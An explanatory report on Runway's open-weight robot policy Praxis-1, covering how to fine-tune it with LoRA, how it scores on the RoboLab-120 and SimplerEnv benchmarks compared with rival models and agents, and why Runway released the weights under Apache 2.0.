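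A data-centre GPU should produce the next plan well before the robot finishes the current one. In Black Forest Labs' measurements, Cosmos 3 Nano needed 0.32 seconds per prediction on a B200, and scaling by size gives about 0.55 seconds for Praxis-1. Runway's release clips, which play at normal speed, show the model moving an arm at a usable pace, but the captions don't identify the computer it ran on.

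A company that finds Jetson Thor too slow can use a larger GPU in a nearby workstation and send the movements to the robot over the local network. This is practical for an arm bolted to a table but harder for a humanoid on a building site, where a dropped connection could leave the robot holding a heavy load with no new instructions.

### Adapting the model to a new robot

Runway's staff fine-tuned the earlier Policy Model for each customer, but developers can fine-tune Praxis-1 themselves with the released code. The process is much the same for most policies. The example here is an arm with two cameras that has to put tennis balls in a box.

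The developer first mounts the cameras where they will stay and records demonstrations by teleoperation. Each recording needs the camera images, the joint readings, the commands and a written instruction, all with matching timestamps. If the recorded commands lag the images by a fifth of a second, the policy will learn to close the gripper a fifth of a second late. The operator should move the ball and the box between recordings, or the policy may learn to reach for one spot. Noble Machines needed half an hour of examples for its planks, but a more varied task could need much more. The developer should keep a few recordings out of the training data for testing.

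The next step is to match the robot's cameras and joints to the model's inputs and outputs. This can be fiddly, because every robot reports its state differently. Runway's sample code for the Policy Model includes a comment that the format "varies by embodiment".

Software usually converts all the readings to a common scale, such as −1 to 1. A joint that turns from −180° to 180° and is at 90° becomes 0.5. A gripper that opens to 8 cm and is open 2 cm becomes −0.5. When the policy returns its movements, the software converts them back. A mistake in this conversion can make a good policy fail. If the arm's controller reads 0.5 as radians, for example, the joint moves to 29° instead of 90°.

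The robot may also have more or fewer joints than the model was built for. In a design like DreamZero's, a robot with an extra arm needs new components to translate its state and movements, and these must learn from the demonstrations alone. Even if the number of joints matches, the same command can move two arms by different amounts, as the *SPACE* test with the UR5 and FR3 showed.

According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, VLA-JEPA automatically fills in for missing camera views and drops surplus ones. This prevents an error message, but the developer should check which view it drops, because losing the wrist camera could mean losing the only clear picture of the ball between the robot's fingers.

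Training comes next, and for a diffusion transformer it works much as it did for DreamZero. The developer should keep several checkpoints to compare, because the last one isn't always the best. A model that trains too long on a small set of recordings can start to memorise them.

As a quick first test, the developer can run the policy on images from the recordings kept out of training and compare its movements with the human operator's. A large error can reveal a mix-up between two joints or cameras before the robot moves. But a policy can differ from the operator and still be right, since there are many good ways to pick up a ball. Only attempts on the robot can show how often the policy succeeds. The developer should start at low speed with an emergency stop within reach, fix the starting positions in advance and count every failure.

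Most projects will repeat these steps several times, adding recordings of situations where the robot failed. Telexistence, which makes robots for shops, fine-tuned DreamZero for work such as handling products at a checkout. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how the two companies built a system for selecting data, training the model and evaluating the results. It notes that grabbing a rice ball is very different from bagging a bottle of tea, so a shop robot may need separate demonstrations for products on the same shelf.

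Runway also adapted Praxis-1 to Google's RT-1 robot. This is a useful test of the method because the robot was new to the model, but Runway reported the result on a simulated benchmark, which does not require mounting a camera or calibrating a real arm.

### How LoRA works

Runway's code supports both full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Much of a transformer consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices, that convert one list of numbers into another. If W is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with

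W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Only B and A change during training.

For example, suppose W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a realistic size for a model of this kind. Full fine-tuning would train

5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 numbers

With LoRA at rank 16, B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they contain

2 × 5,120 × 16 = 163,840 numbers

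or about 0.6% as many. The product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added. But A first squeezes the 5,120 incoming numbers down to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 5,120. LoRA can therefore adjust W only in ways that pass through this narrow middle. A higher rank allows more complicated changes, and rank 32 would double the count.

Developers usually set B to zero at the start of training, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes it gradually. Afterward, the developer can add BA to W permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

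NVIDIA's *Video2World LoRA Post-training with Cosmos Nemo Assets*, a guide for a smaller video model, says LoRA trains about 1–2% of the parameters. For Praxis-1, that would be roughly 270 to 550 million parameters, or about 0.5 to 1.1 GB. A company could keep one 55 GB copy of the original model and a small file for each robot or task, such as one for tennis balls and another for mugs.

### When to train all the weights

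Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model. For every weight it trains, the software typically stores the weight itself, a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. That comes to about 16 bytes per weight in a common setup:

27.3 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 437 GB

This would fill more than five H100s before counting the intermediate results, so a developer would realistically need a server with eight. With LoRA, the original weights still take up 54.6 GB, but only the added numbers need the full 16 bytes. If these amount to 1% of the model, the total is

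54.6 + 0.273 × 16 ≈ 59 GB

The intermediate results need additional memory and can be large for video. An RTX PRO 6000 might be enough for short clips at low resolution, which would make fine-tuning feasible for a small robotics company.

LoRA is also safer when there are few recordings. A model with 27 billion adjustable weights can easily memorise a hundred demonstrations and lose some of what it learned from video. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* suggests LoRA for MolmoAct2, another robot model, when the developer has fewer than 200 real-world demonstrations, but only for the part that handles vision and language. The part that produces the movements stays fully trainable, which the documentation calls crucial for performance. A similar mixture may be useful for Praxis-1 policies.

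The same documentation usually recommends full fine-tuning for larger datasets. It also makes more sense when the new robot differs greatly from those in the original training data, since LoRA's low-rank updates may be too limited to represent the necessary changes. Ye and colleagues got worse results with LoRA, but those results may not carry over to Praxis-1 because they started from a video model that had never produced a robot movement. Praxis-1 already produces movements, so adapting it to another arm with similar cameras should take a smaller change. For a humanoid with five-fingered hands, a company with enough GPUs would do well to try both methods on the same recordings and compare them on the robot.

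## Benchmark results at release and in the following weeks

Runway published two simulation benchmark results with the model's weights. On RoboLab-120, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of attempts, which Runway presented as the best score for a world action model. On SimplerEnv, an older benchmark, it succeeded in 80.0%.

### How RoboLab-120 works

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 120 hand-picked tasks in which a simulated arm moves objects around on a table. The simulation copies the DROID set-up, which has a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, one camera beside the table and another on the wrist. The policies in the paper had trained on real DROID recordings, not in the simulator. On many older benchmarks, developers train and test in the same simulated scenes, so a high score may only show that the policy has memorised them.

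Each task tests one or more of three competencies. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives an example of each:

- Visual, which covers colour, size and type of object: "Put the small red cup in the bin."
- Procedural, which covers stacking, turning things the right way up and working out how to handle them: standing every mug upright, then stacking only the red ones on a shelf.
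- Relational, which covers counting, positions and words such as "or": "Pick the orange or the lime and put it in the bowl."

A formula sets the difficulty:

difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill

The weight is 0 for recognising objects, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedural reasoning and 3 for turning objects over or other dynamic work. Tasks that score up to 2 are simple, those that score 3 or 4 are moderate, and those that score 5 or more are complex. Putting one tennis ball in a box would score 1. Turning two mugs the right way up would score 2 + 3 = 5.

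A policy normally gets ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in all. Software checks where the objects end up and scores each attempt as a success or failure, with partial credit recorded separately. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the robot passed after putting all the plastic bottles in the bin as instructed, even though it also put in an orange.

The evidence that the ranking carries over to real robots is limited but encouraging. Yang, Dagli and colleagues compared four policies' RoboLab-120 scores with their ratings on RoboArena, the real-robot testing network that Runway used in its simulator study, and found the same order. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would match by chance one time in 24. All four policies were VLAs that scored between 3.4% and 28.0%, so the comparison doesn't help much in judging a three-point gap between two WAMs.

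In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) later tested FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 on real Franka arms, with nine attempts at each of 12 tasks. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 45.4% of attempts and π0.5 in 27.8%, compared with 42.9% and 28.0% on RoboLab-120. The tasks were different, so the close match is partly luck, but the two policies, one of them a WAM, ranked in the same order.

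The benchmark covers only part of what Runway showed in its September clips. It has rigid objects but no cloth, cables or bags, and few tasks that need careful control of force. It keeps the cameras in their usual places. When Yang, Dagli and colleagues moved the wrist camera in two easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with at least 90% when they changed the lighting. A developer who mounts a camera slightly differently could therefore get much worse results than those on the leaderboard.

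### The whole leaderboard

Runway's release announcement has a table headed "RoboLab-120 Leaderboard" that lists Praxis-1 at 46.2%, FLUX 3 Action at 42.9%, Cosmos3 Nano at 36.8% and π0.5 at 28.0%. All four have open weights, so the table is useful to a developer choosing a model to download, but it omits three systems that were already on the leaderboard with higher scores. Bagherieh and colleagues give all three scores in their paper, which Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026) summarised on 9 November, two days before Runway's release. Apple's system, AMP1, has since taken first place.

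The table below shows NVIDIA's leaderboard as of 5 December 2026. The information on weights comes from Runway and a list that Black Forest Labs published in September. A dash means the sources give no figure or status.

| Rank | System | Type | Success | Parameters | Memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Agent | 86.0% | – | – | Uses private models |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agent | 57.1% | – | – | Uses a private model |
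| 3 | Lakeside | "LWM" | 51.0% | 5 billion | 27 GB | – |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 8 billion | 30 GB | – |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 46.2% | 27.3 billion | 70 GB | Open |
| 6= | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 42.9% | 7 billion | 69 GB | Open |
| 6= | Cosmic | Planner | 42.3% | 0.35 billion | 10 GB | – |
| 7= | HiDream-O1-Embodied | VLA | 39.9% | 6 billion | 16 GB | – |
| 7= | Atomic-WAM | WAM with a vision-language model | 39.6% | 16.2 billion | 40 GB | – |
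| 7= | OASIS WAM | WAM with a vision-language model | 39.0% | 16 billion or more | 40 GB | Closed |
| 8 | Cosmos3 Nano | WAM | 36.8% | 16 billion | 40 GB | Open |
| 9 | Phoenix | Planner | 34.4% | 0.25 billion | 14 GB | Closed |
| 10 | BiMind v0.1 | VLA | 33.3% | 7 billion | 14 GB | Closed |
| 11= | VoLo | Agent with a VLA | 28.2% | – | 80 GB | – |
| 11= | π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 3.3 billion | Over 8 GB | Open |
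| 12 | DreamZero | WAM | 25.7% | 14 billion | 2 × 80 GB | Open |
| 13 | Cosmos3 Edge | WAM | 22.9% | 4 billion | 9 GB | Open |
| 14 | π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% | 3 billion | Over 8 GB | Open |
| 15 | GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% | 3 billion | 24 GB | Open |
| 16 | π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 3.3 billion | Over 8 GB | Open |
| 17 | paligemma-binning | VLA | 3.4% | 3 billion | Over 8 GB | Open |

AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI are agents, in which a general AI model like those behind chatbots controls the arm. Cosmic and Phoenix combine AI models with task and motion planning, conventional software that works out movements from the geometry of the scene. BiMind v0.5 is a VLA. Lakeside is harder to classify because NVIDIA labels it "LWM" without explaining the abbreviation.

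NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process, so Praxis-1 could stay in fifth place for a while even if better policies appear.

### Runway's two claims

Runway calls Praxis-1 "the top-performing world action model on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard". This is true by the leaderboard's own labels, but Lakeside's classification is doubtful. The "WM" in its label, "LWM", probably stands for "world model", and a world model that controls a robot might well count as a world action model (WAM) too. NVIDIA lists Lakeside separately from the WAMs, as do Bagherieh and colleagues.

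The words "on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard" also matter, because a paper had already reported a higher score for another WAM. In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an AI model explain each short stretch of movement in the existing DROID recordings, covering why it made sense and what it should achieve. They then fine-tuned Cosmos3 Nano to use such explanations, and its success rate on RoboLab-120 rose from 36.8% to 48.8% without new demonstrations. The paper dates from October, the month before Runway's release.

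Runway also claims that Praxis-1 "outperforms every open-weight VLA". The highest-scoring VLA on the leaderboard that is known to be open-weight is π0.5, which is 18 points behind Praxis-1. BiMind v0.5 scores three points higher than Praxis-1, so the claim is false if BiMind v0.5's weights are open. They probably aren't, since Black Forest Labs lists the previous version as closed.

Even so, "every" is too broad, because Runway's evidence supports only the claim that Praxis-1 beats the open VLAs on the leaderboard. With the same fine-tuning method, Puthumanaillam and colleagues raised π0.5 to 45.3%, less than a point below Praxis-1 and well within the margin of error. Other VLAs have no RoboLab-120 score, including WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, whose name suggests that it is open source. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh et al., 2026) ranks it first among 44 policies across four other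 benchmarks.

### How large is the lead over FLUX 3 Action?

Praxis-1 succeeded in 555 of 1,200 attempts, or 46.25%. If the attempts are independent, the standard error is

√(0.4625 × 0.5375 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0144

or 1.44 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 49%. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 515 attempts, 40 fewer. The lead is 3.3 points, with a standard error of

√(1.44² + 1.43²) ≈ 2.03 points

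and an interval from −0.6 to 7.3. The result is therefore compatible with no lead at all. The same goes for BiMind v0.5's lead over Praxis-1, which is 2.9 points with an interval from −1.1 to 6.9. The leads over Cosmos3 Nano and π0.5 are much too large to be chance.

These intervals are approximate because the attempts come in groups of ten. All ten attempts at a task use the same objects and instruction, so a policy that confuses oranges with limes may fail every one. In the extreme case, each task would end in ten successes or ten failures. The 1,200 attempts would then be no more informative about new tasks than one attempt at each of the 120 tasks, and the interval for Praxis-1 would widen to about 37% to 55%.

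Grouping attempts by task can also make a comparison more precise. Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action attempted the same tasks, so a task that both fail does not affect the gap between their scores. If a developer cares only about these 120 tasks, a policy that always passes some and always fails the rest will get the same score every time. Calculating a better interval would require the results for each task. For gaps of less than ten points, Yang, Dagli and colleagues recommend at least 100 attempts per task, ten times as many as Praxis-1 made.

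Black Forest Labs has tested its own model more thoroughly, and one version of FLUX 3 Action averaged 42.2%, with a standard error of 0.36 points. Praxis-1 leads that average by 4.0 points, with an interval of about 1 to 7, so it is probably the better model on this benchmark, but not by much.

### Harder tasks

The overall lead hides a difference between easy and hard tasks.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Difference in points | 95% interval |
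|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 64 | 46.9% | 49.1% | −2.2 | −7.7 to 3.3 |
| Moderate | 39 | 47.9% | 39.2% | 8.7 | 1.8 to 15.7 |
| Complex | 17 | 40.0% | 28.2% | 11.8 | 1.8 to 21.8 |

Praxis-1 had 14 fewer successes than FLUX 3 Action on simple tasks, 34 more on moderate ones and 20 more on complex ones. On these figures, a developer who only needs a robot to put single objects in a box has no reason to choose Praxis-1, which has four times as many parameters.

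On complex tasks, only the two agents and Lakeside did better than Praxis-1, and BiMind v0.5 fell to 32.4%. Praxis-1's result is a little surprising, since Runway reportedly acknowledges that the model is weaker at long sequences of actions. There were only 17 complex tasks, so two or three that happened to suit Praxis-1 could account for much of its lead. A short task can also count as complex if it involves turning objects over.

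The results by competency are less clear. On relational tasks, Praxis-1, FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos3 Nano are nearly tied, with 207, 208 and 207 successes in 420 attempts each. Praxis-1 leads FLUX 3 Action by about three points on visual tasks and four on procedural ones. BiMind v0.5, a VLA, beats Praxis-1 in all three categories, so the type of model alone can't explain the results. This includes procedural tasks, where video pretraining might be expected to help most because they depend on how objects move and fit together.

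### Size and speed

Praxis-1 has more parameters than any other model whose full size the leaderboard gives. Lakeside scores almost five points higher with less than a fifth as many parameters, and chance is unlikely to explain that lead. Cosmic comes within four points of Praxis-1 with about 350 million parameters, but it also uses depth images, which Praxis-1 doesn't.

Model size seems to help within a family, since Cosmos3 Nano scores 14 points more than the smaller Cosmos3 Edge. Across families, training matters at least as much. FLUX 3 Action has half as many parameters as DreamZero but scores 17 points more.

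The leaderboard also measures how the arm moves. Praxis-1's gripper averages 6.7 cm per second, compared with 7.4 for FLUX 3 Action and 5.4 for π0.5, and its movements are among the smoothest. These speeds apparently exclude the time the model spends computing, because AMP1 has the fastest gripper, at 8.1 cm per second, even though it computes for minutes in real trials. The leaderboard therefore doesn't visibly penalize large models for being slow, and the success rate doesn't show how well Praxis-1 would work on a small computer inside a robot.

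### Agents without robot training

AMP1 is a harness, software that gives a general AI model camera images, depth measurements and a way to write and run code that moves the arm. It has no robot-control network of its own and needs no demonstrations. The model looks at the scene, makes a movement, checks the result and decides what to do next. When a book lay too flat to grip, for example, it pushed the book to the edge of the table and picked it up from there.

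AMP1's success rate depends heavily on the model it uses. In Apple's tests, it succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5, which is worse than Praxis-1. Without depth measurements, AMP1 still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with Opus 5.5, so they are not the main reason for its success.

Scores also depend on the harness. Two agents use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but SenseNova-RoboRSI scored 57.1% and Astranomy scored 74.8%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also reports 57.1% for a GPT-6 Astra agent, which may be SenseNova-RoboRSI.

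Apple's researchers traced 121 of AMP1's 173 failures with Gemini to the benchmark. Some objects were too wide or heavy for the gripper, and sometimes the software rejected a correct result. The highest score achievable in practice on RoboLab-120 may therefore be closer to 90% than 100%, and Praxis-1 is still well below that.

A policy like Praxis-1 is faster than an agent like AMP1. In Apple's real-robot trials, AMP1, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 all succeeded every time at putting a cube and a banana in a bowl. On average, FLUX 3 Action took 30 seconds, π0.5 took 26, and AMP1 took 182, including 138 spent reasoning. Bagherieh and colleagues concede that agents like AMP1 are not yet practical, but add that a policy that fails every other task isn't practical either.

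Learned policies may also remain better at fine control. Yang, Goh and colleagues found that agents did better than expected on open-ended tasks but about seven points worse on tasks that need precision, though they had data on only three agents, all tested on a single benchmark. Uncomfortably for Runway, general AI models have overtaken its policy without any robot training, whether from demonstrations or from video made for the purpose.

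### SimplerEnv and the RT-1 comparison

SimplerEnv, also called SIMPLER, is the simulated benchmark that mimic-video used to compare video pretraining with image-and-text pretraining. It dates from May 2024 and covers two real robots, Google's robot and a small arm called WidowX. Its tasks include closing a drawer, putting an apple in a drawer and putting a carrot on a plate.

For this test, Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 for the Google robot, which was not in its training data. It reports 80.0% success, compared with 52.4% for RT-1, Google's original policy for that robot. The result is decent evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to an unfamiliar robot. But Runway didn't say in its announcement how much data it used for fine-tuning, which tasks it tested, or how many attempts it ran. Google had collected about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, and if Runway used most of them, the test shows little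 about how Praxis-1 would do with half an hour of recordings.

RT-1 is a weak baseline: it came out in December 2022, almost four years before Praxis-1, and ranks 26th of the 44 policies compared by Yang, Goh and colleagues. They consider a benchmark saturated when the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the benchmark's tasks. By that definition, SimplerEnv's Google robot tasks were saturated around the end of 2024, seven months after release.

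The same study gives a rough idea of what a strong recent model would score. It puts policies and tasks on one Elo scale, like the ratings of chess players, where the expected success rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((task difficulty − policy rating) / 400))

RT-1 has a rating of 1578 and succeeds 53% of the time at putting the apple in the drawer. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite has a rating of 2078, and the researchers estimate that it would succeed 95% of the time.

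The study doesn't include Praxis-1, but the Elo formula can give a crude estimate of its rating. An increase from 52.4% to 80.0% corresponds to about 224 Elo points, which would put Praxis-1 at around 1,800. That is slightly above π0.5 (1,762) and below the eight best policies, which are all rated above 1,900. The estimate treats a whole set of tasks as one, so it could easily be off by a hundred points. A fairer test would be to fine-tune π0.5 or FLUX 3 Action on the same Google recordings and run all three models on the same tasks.

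### Tests by outsiders

By early December, the weights had been public for less than four weeks, and most of the published scores still came from Runway. The RoboLab-120 entry is the closest thing to an outside check, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether NVIDIA or Runway ran the 1,200 attempts.

Bagherieh and colleagues downloaded FLUX 3 Action and repeated RoboLab-120 with vaguer instructions, a result missing from the leaderboard. Its success rate fell from 42.9% to 28.4%, while AMP1 with Gemini stayed at 84.0%. Anyone with a large enough GPU can now run the same test on Praxis-1. It would be a useful first outside test because ambiguous instructions are among the weaknesses Runway reportedly acknowledges, and its release announcement gives only one RoboLab-120 score.

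## Why Runway released the weights

Outsiders can run such tests because Runway released Praxis-1's weights for free. It doesn't do this with its leading video models, which customers pay for by subscription, by use or by licence. Runway has cited American industry and the needs of robot makers as reasons for the decision, and its emphasis shifted between the announcement and the release.

### From national leadership to robot makers

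In September, Runway argued mostly from the national interest. It called American leadership in physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) critical for regaining the lead in manufacturing, raising productivity and protecting the US and its allies. It said this leadership would require more investment and "a level of interoperability and openness from American models" that did not yet exist for physical uses. Runway mentioned hardware developers only in the last sentence, where it said they would gain flexibility and control.

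The November version is shorter. Runway kept the point about American leadership and the complaint about openness, but dropped the points about manufacturing, productivity and allies. It gave more weight to hardware developers, who could now "run, inspect and adapt" a model on their own terms, and added inspection as a new reason for the release.

In October, Runway executive Kamil Sindi presented open weights as a way for the US to regain its industrial lead while leaving hardware makers some flexibility, according to Le Fil Robotique. The publication reports that Andy Chen, Runway's head of robotics, again argued for American leadership in physical AI at the release.

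Anyone can download the weights, including a robot maker in Shenzhen, which weakens this argument. Le Fil Robotique points out that European firms can adapt the model too. A free model could still help the US if foreign developers who build on it buy American chips and services. The robots themselves may come from other countries. The Rundown Robotics, a newsletter, describes an NVIDIA research humanoid that combines the company's computer and open software with a body from Unitree, a Chinese company, and hands from Sharpa, a Singaporean one.

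The argument about robot makers is stronger. O'Shei thinks the licence and the fine-tuning code matter more than the benchmark ranking. A company with an unusual actuator normally has to choose between using a closed cloud service and training a small policy from scratch. The cloud provider receives the robot's data and can change the model or the price. The small policy belongs to the company but starts with no knowledge of the world. With open weights, the company can start from a large model and keep control of it.

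A licence does little for interoperability, because robot arms can still respond differently to the same command and laboratories can still record their data in different formats. Runway's support for the shared LeRobot format probably helps more.

### What Apache 2.0 permits

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence in use since 2004, lets anyone use, change, share and sell the licensed work without paying or asking permission. Standard Bots, for example, could fine-tune Praxis-1, sell it inside the RO1 arm and keep the new weights secret.

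The licence places light conditions on anyone who passes the model on. They must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also covers any Runway patents that the model necessarily uses, but a company that sues over patents in the model loses that protection. The licence doesn't grant the right to use Runway's name as a brand.

The licence's copyright permission is irrevocable, so Runway could keep a better successor closed but could not start charging existing users for this version. The licence also gives no warranty that the model works, suits a particular purpose or avoids infringing others' rights, so a robot maker takes on those risks unless it signs a separate contract.

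### Are American robot models less open?

Runway's claim about American models is hard to reconcile with its own benchmark table. Two of the three rivals in that table, Cosmos3 Nano and π0.5, are American models with open weights. Nearly all the other open models on NVIDIA's leaderboard also come from American developers. The exception is FLUX 3 Action, made by the German company Black Forest Labs.

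Some American developers publish more than Runway does. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released its robot model MolmoAct 2 with training code, fine-tuning scripts and more than 720 hours of demonstrations on a two-armed robot. NVIDIA offers GR00T 1.7 with an open dataset of more than 350,000 real and simulated robot movements and 57 million grasps, which users have downloaded over 15 million times. NVIDIA describes GR00T 1.7 as "the first open and commercially viable robot foundation model". That description is generous, since Physical Intelligence had already published models that companies could use commercially, but it is hard to reconcile with Runway's claim that openness is missing.

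The claim is more reasonable if it refers to licences. Physical Intelligence published the code for π0.5 under Apache 2.0, but built the model on Google's PaliGemma. Google's terms for PaliGemma prohibit certain uses and require developers who distribute a model based on it to pass on those restrictions. Praxis-1 doesn't have a list of prohibited uses. Black Forest Labs has published the weights and code of FLUX 3 Action, along with a report on how it trained the model. Its earlier image models had various licences, some of which ruled out commercial use, so "open weights" from the same developer can mean different things to a business.

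Licences for Chinese models vary in the same way. Robbyant, a robotics company owned by Ant Group, released LingBot-VA under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. AgiBot, which makes humanoid robots in Shanghai, published its GO-1 model under a licence that forbids it. Runway's licence therefore matches those of the more permissive Chinese releases.

Other companies keep their weights closed. Dyna Robotics, a Californian start-up, supplies robots that run its own model, and Figure does the same with its humanoids, which run Helix. These companies sell the whole robot system, so releasing the weights would mostly help their competitors. Runway doesn't make robots, and it gains if many robot makers use its model.

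Ai2's complaint is more precise than Runway's. It says that some teams release weights, fewer release data, and almost none publish enough for other researchers to study the work closely or improve on it. By that standard, Praxis-1 is a fairly typical release, easy to use in a product but impossible for outsiders to reproduce.

### The Cosmos Coalition

Runway also links the release to the Cosmos Coalition, a group that develops open world models for robots and other machines. Runway's *Introducing the Cosmos Coalition* (2026), dated 1 June, describes the members as NVIDIA, Runway and "a set of leading AI labs", without naming the others. The members are to share infrastructure and contribute research. The first project is a base model that Runway and NVIDIA are developing together.

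Praxis-1 is probably not that model. Runway says it built Praxis-1 on the video pretraining behind its own world models, and does not credit NVIDIA with any part in the training. In the release announcement, Runway says only that Praxis-1 "builds on" the company's work in the coalition.

Training large video models takes a great deal of computing, and the coalition's shared infrastructure may reduce Runway's costs, although Runway doesn't say how much computing it receives. The partnership also helps Runway reach NVIDIA's users, who include three million robotics developers by NVIDIA's count. NVIDIA's tools are closely tied to LeRobot, where many of these developers would look for a new policy. NVIDIA's tutorials for Praxis-1 save Runway some of the work of supporting users.

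NVIDIA probably benefits mainly from demand for its chips. Every processor Runway lists as supported is an NVIDIA product. The Rundown Robotics makes the same point about NVIDIA's open humanoid project, writing that the future of robotics may be open, "but it still runs on its chips." The licence allows developers to adapt Praxis-1 to other companies' processors, but they would have to do that work themselves. NVIDIA also gets Runway's expertise in video, which Ming-Yu Liu, the head of NVIDIA's Cosmos research, named as Runway's contribution to the coalition.

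Runway and NVIDIA also compete, because Praxis-1 is an alternative to NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 and GR00T. This does NVIDIA little harm, since a robot maker who switches from Cosmos 3 to Praxis-1 still needs an NVIDIA processor. But NVIDIA is also an investor in Runway and runs the leaderboard on which Runway bases its main claim. Software calculates the score, and there is no sign that these ties affected it, but a result from a group without ties to either company would be more convincing.

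### What Runway can sell around a free model

Runway's interest in robotics was commercial from early on. In a September article about Runway's future revenue, TechCrunch (2025) reported that the company was building a robotics team and adapting its models for makers of robots and self-driving cars. A year later, Germanidis said robotics would be "one of the biggest applications of world models" (Runway's announcement about Kinetix).

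Before Praxis-1, Runway offered robot makers custom services and licences. It now puts the free weights first on its robotics page and invites anyone planning a deployment to contact its robotics team. Runway hasn't published prices for this help. A factory could easily need it, because choosing the cameras, recording good demonstrations and making the model fast enough are all difficult, and few warehouses employ someone who has done them.

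Runway also offers companies a paid annual licence to the weights of its closed models, which they can run and fine-tune on their own computers, according to its sales page, *Model licensing*. The package includes several checkpoints, a training script and help from the researchers who built the model. One suggested use is building a robot policy on "Runway's World Action Model".

On the same page, Runway argues against using free models. "Open weights hand you a weaker model and a to-do list," it tells potential customers, adding that open-source models come without support from researchers. This seems to conflict with the Praxis-1 announcement, which calls the model state of the art and says developers have everything they need to adapt it. The page covers all of Runway's models, and the warning makes more sense for video, where the company keeps its best models closed.

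A robot maker can already download the weights of Praxis-1 and the fine-tuning code, so a paid licence has to include something more, perhaps the researchers' time or a stronger model that Runway hasn't released. The stronger model is only a guess, because Runway doesn't specify which world action model it licenses. Runway promised open weights for Praxis-1, but neither announcement commits it to releasing the next version.

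Runway may also earn money from hosting. It invites developers to try Praxis-1 on its own platform, Runway Dev, where it normally charges by use. Reactor also runs the model for customers, but whether Runway earns anything from this is not public.

The less direct benefits are a matter of inference, but they are plausible:

- Feedback. Three partners can find only some of a model's faults. Hundreds of laboratories with different robots would find more, and might publish fixes. Germanidis has described "a community of researchers contributing back" as a reason for working in the open.
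- A place in developers' habits. Le Fil Robotique interprets the choice of Apache 2.0 and LeRobot as an attempt to make Praxis-1 a default component. A company that has built its data collection around one model is more likely to buy the next version.
- Customers for the simulator. Everyone who fine-tunes Praxis-1 ends up with several checkpoints to compare, which is the job Runway designed GWM Robotics to do.

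Competition probably mattered too. When Runway announced Praxis-1, developers could already download FLUX 3 Action, which scores only about three points lower on RoboLab-120. A newcomer to robotics would have had trouble charging for such a small lead, so Runway gave up little revenue by releasing the weights. The release did carry a risk, because Praxis-1 also predicts video, and Apache 2.0 allows a rival video company to study and reuse what the model learned from Runway's pretraining.

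### The training videos

Runway kept the pretraining videos and the robot recordings private, and the list of released software doesn't include the pretraining code. Outsiders therefore can't repeat Runway's comparison of web video and teleoperated video.

The two announcements describe the videos only in general terms, as "large-scale", "third-person" or "web video", and don't list the sources or give the total number of hours. The best-known account of where Runway gets its videos comes from the tech site 404 Media, which in July 2024 published details of an internal Runway spreadsheet listing YouTube channels and videos. The channels belonged to companies such as Disney, Netflix and Sony, and to popular creators. A former employee told the site that Runway's staff had searched for good channels, and that the company then downloaded the videos with software that used proxies to avoid being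 blocked by Google.

The spreadsheet is weak evidence about the data behind Praxis-1, because it concerned Gen-3, a video generator Runway released more than two years earlier, and 404 Media could not confirm that every listed video was used in training. It does show why "effectively limitless" video is less freely available than it sounds, since YouTube's terms forbid downloading without permission and the people who made the videos hold the copyright.

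A group of artists sued Runway and three other companies for copyright infringement over Stable Diffusion, an earlier open image generator that Runway helped to develop. In August 2024 a federal judge in California allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. That case is about images, and the ruling did not decide whether the training was legal. Apache 2.0 offers no protection to a company that builds on Praxis-1 if someone later objects to the model's training data. A large customer might want a paid contract for that reason alone.

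### Safety after the release

Runway can't take the weights back. It published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted its pages there in August 2024, but by then other people had copies, and the model is still easy to find. If someone discovered a dangerous fault in Praxis-1, Runway could publish a corrected version, but each user would have to download it, repeat the fine-tuning and test the robot again. The Apache 2.0 license also doesn't limit what people may use the robot for.

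The company that builds or installs the robot therefore has to limit its speed, force and range of movement. These limits are usually set in a safety controller separate from the policy. If the policy outputs a movement at one metre per second and the limit is 0.25 metres per second, the controller slows or stops the arm. This limit would have little effect on Praxis-1's ordinary work, since its gripper moved far more slowly than that on RoboLab-120. A speed limit doesn't prevent every accident, because a slow arm can still drop a heavy plank on someone's foot.

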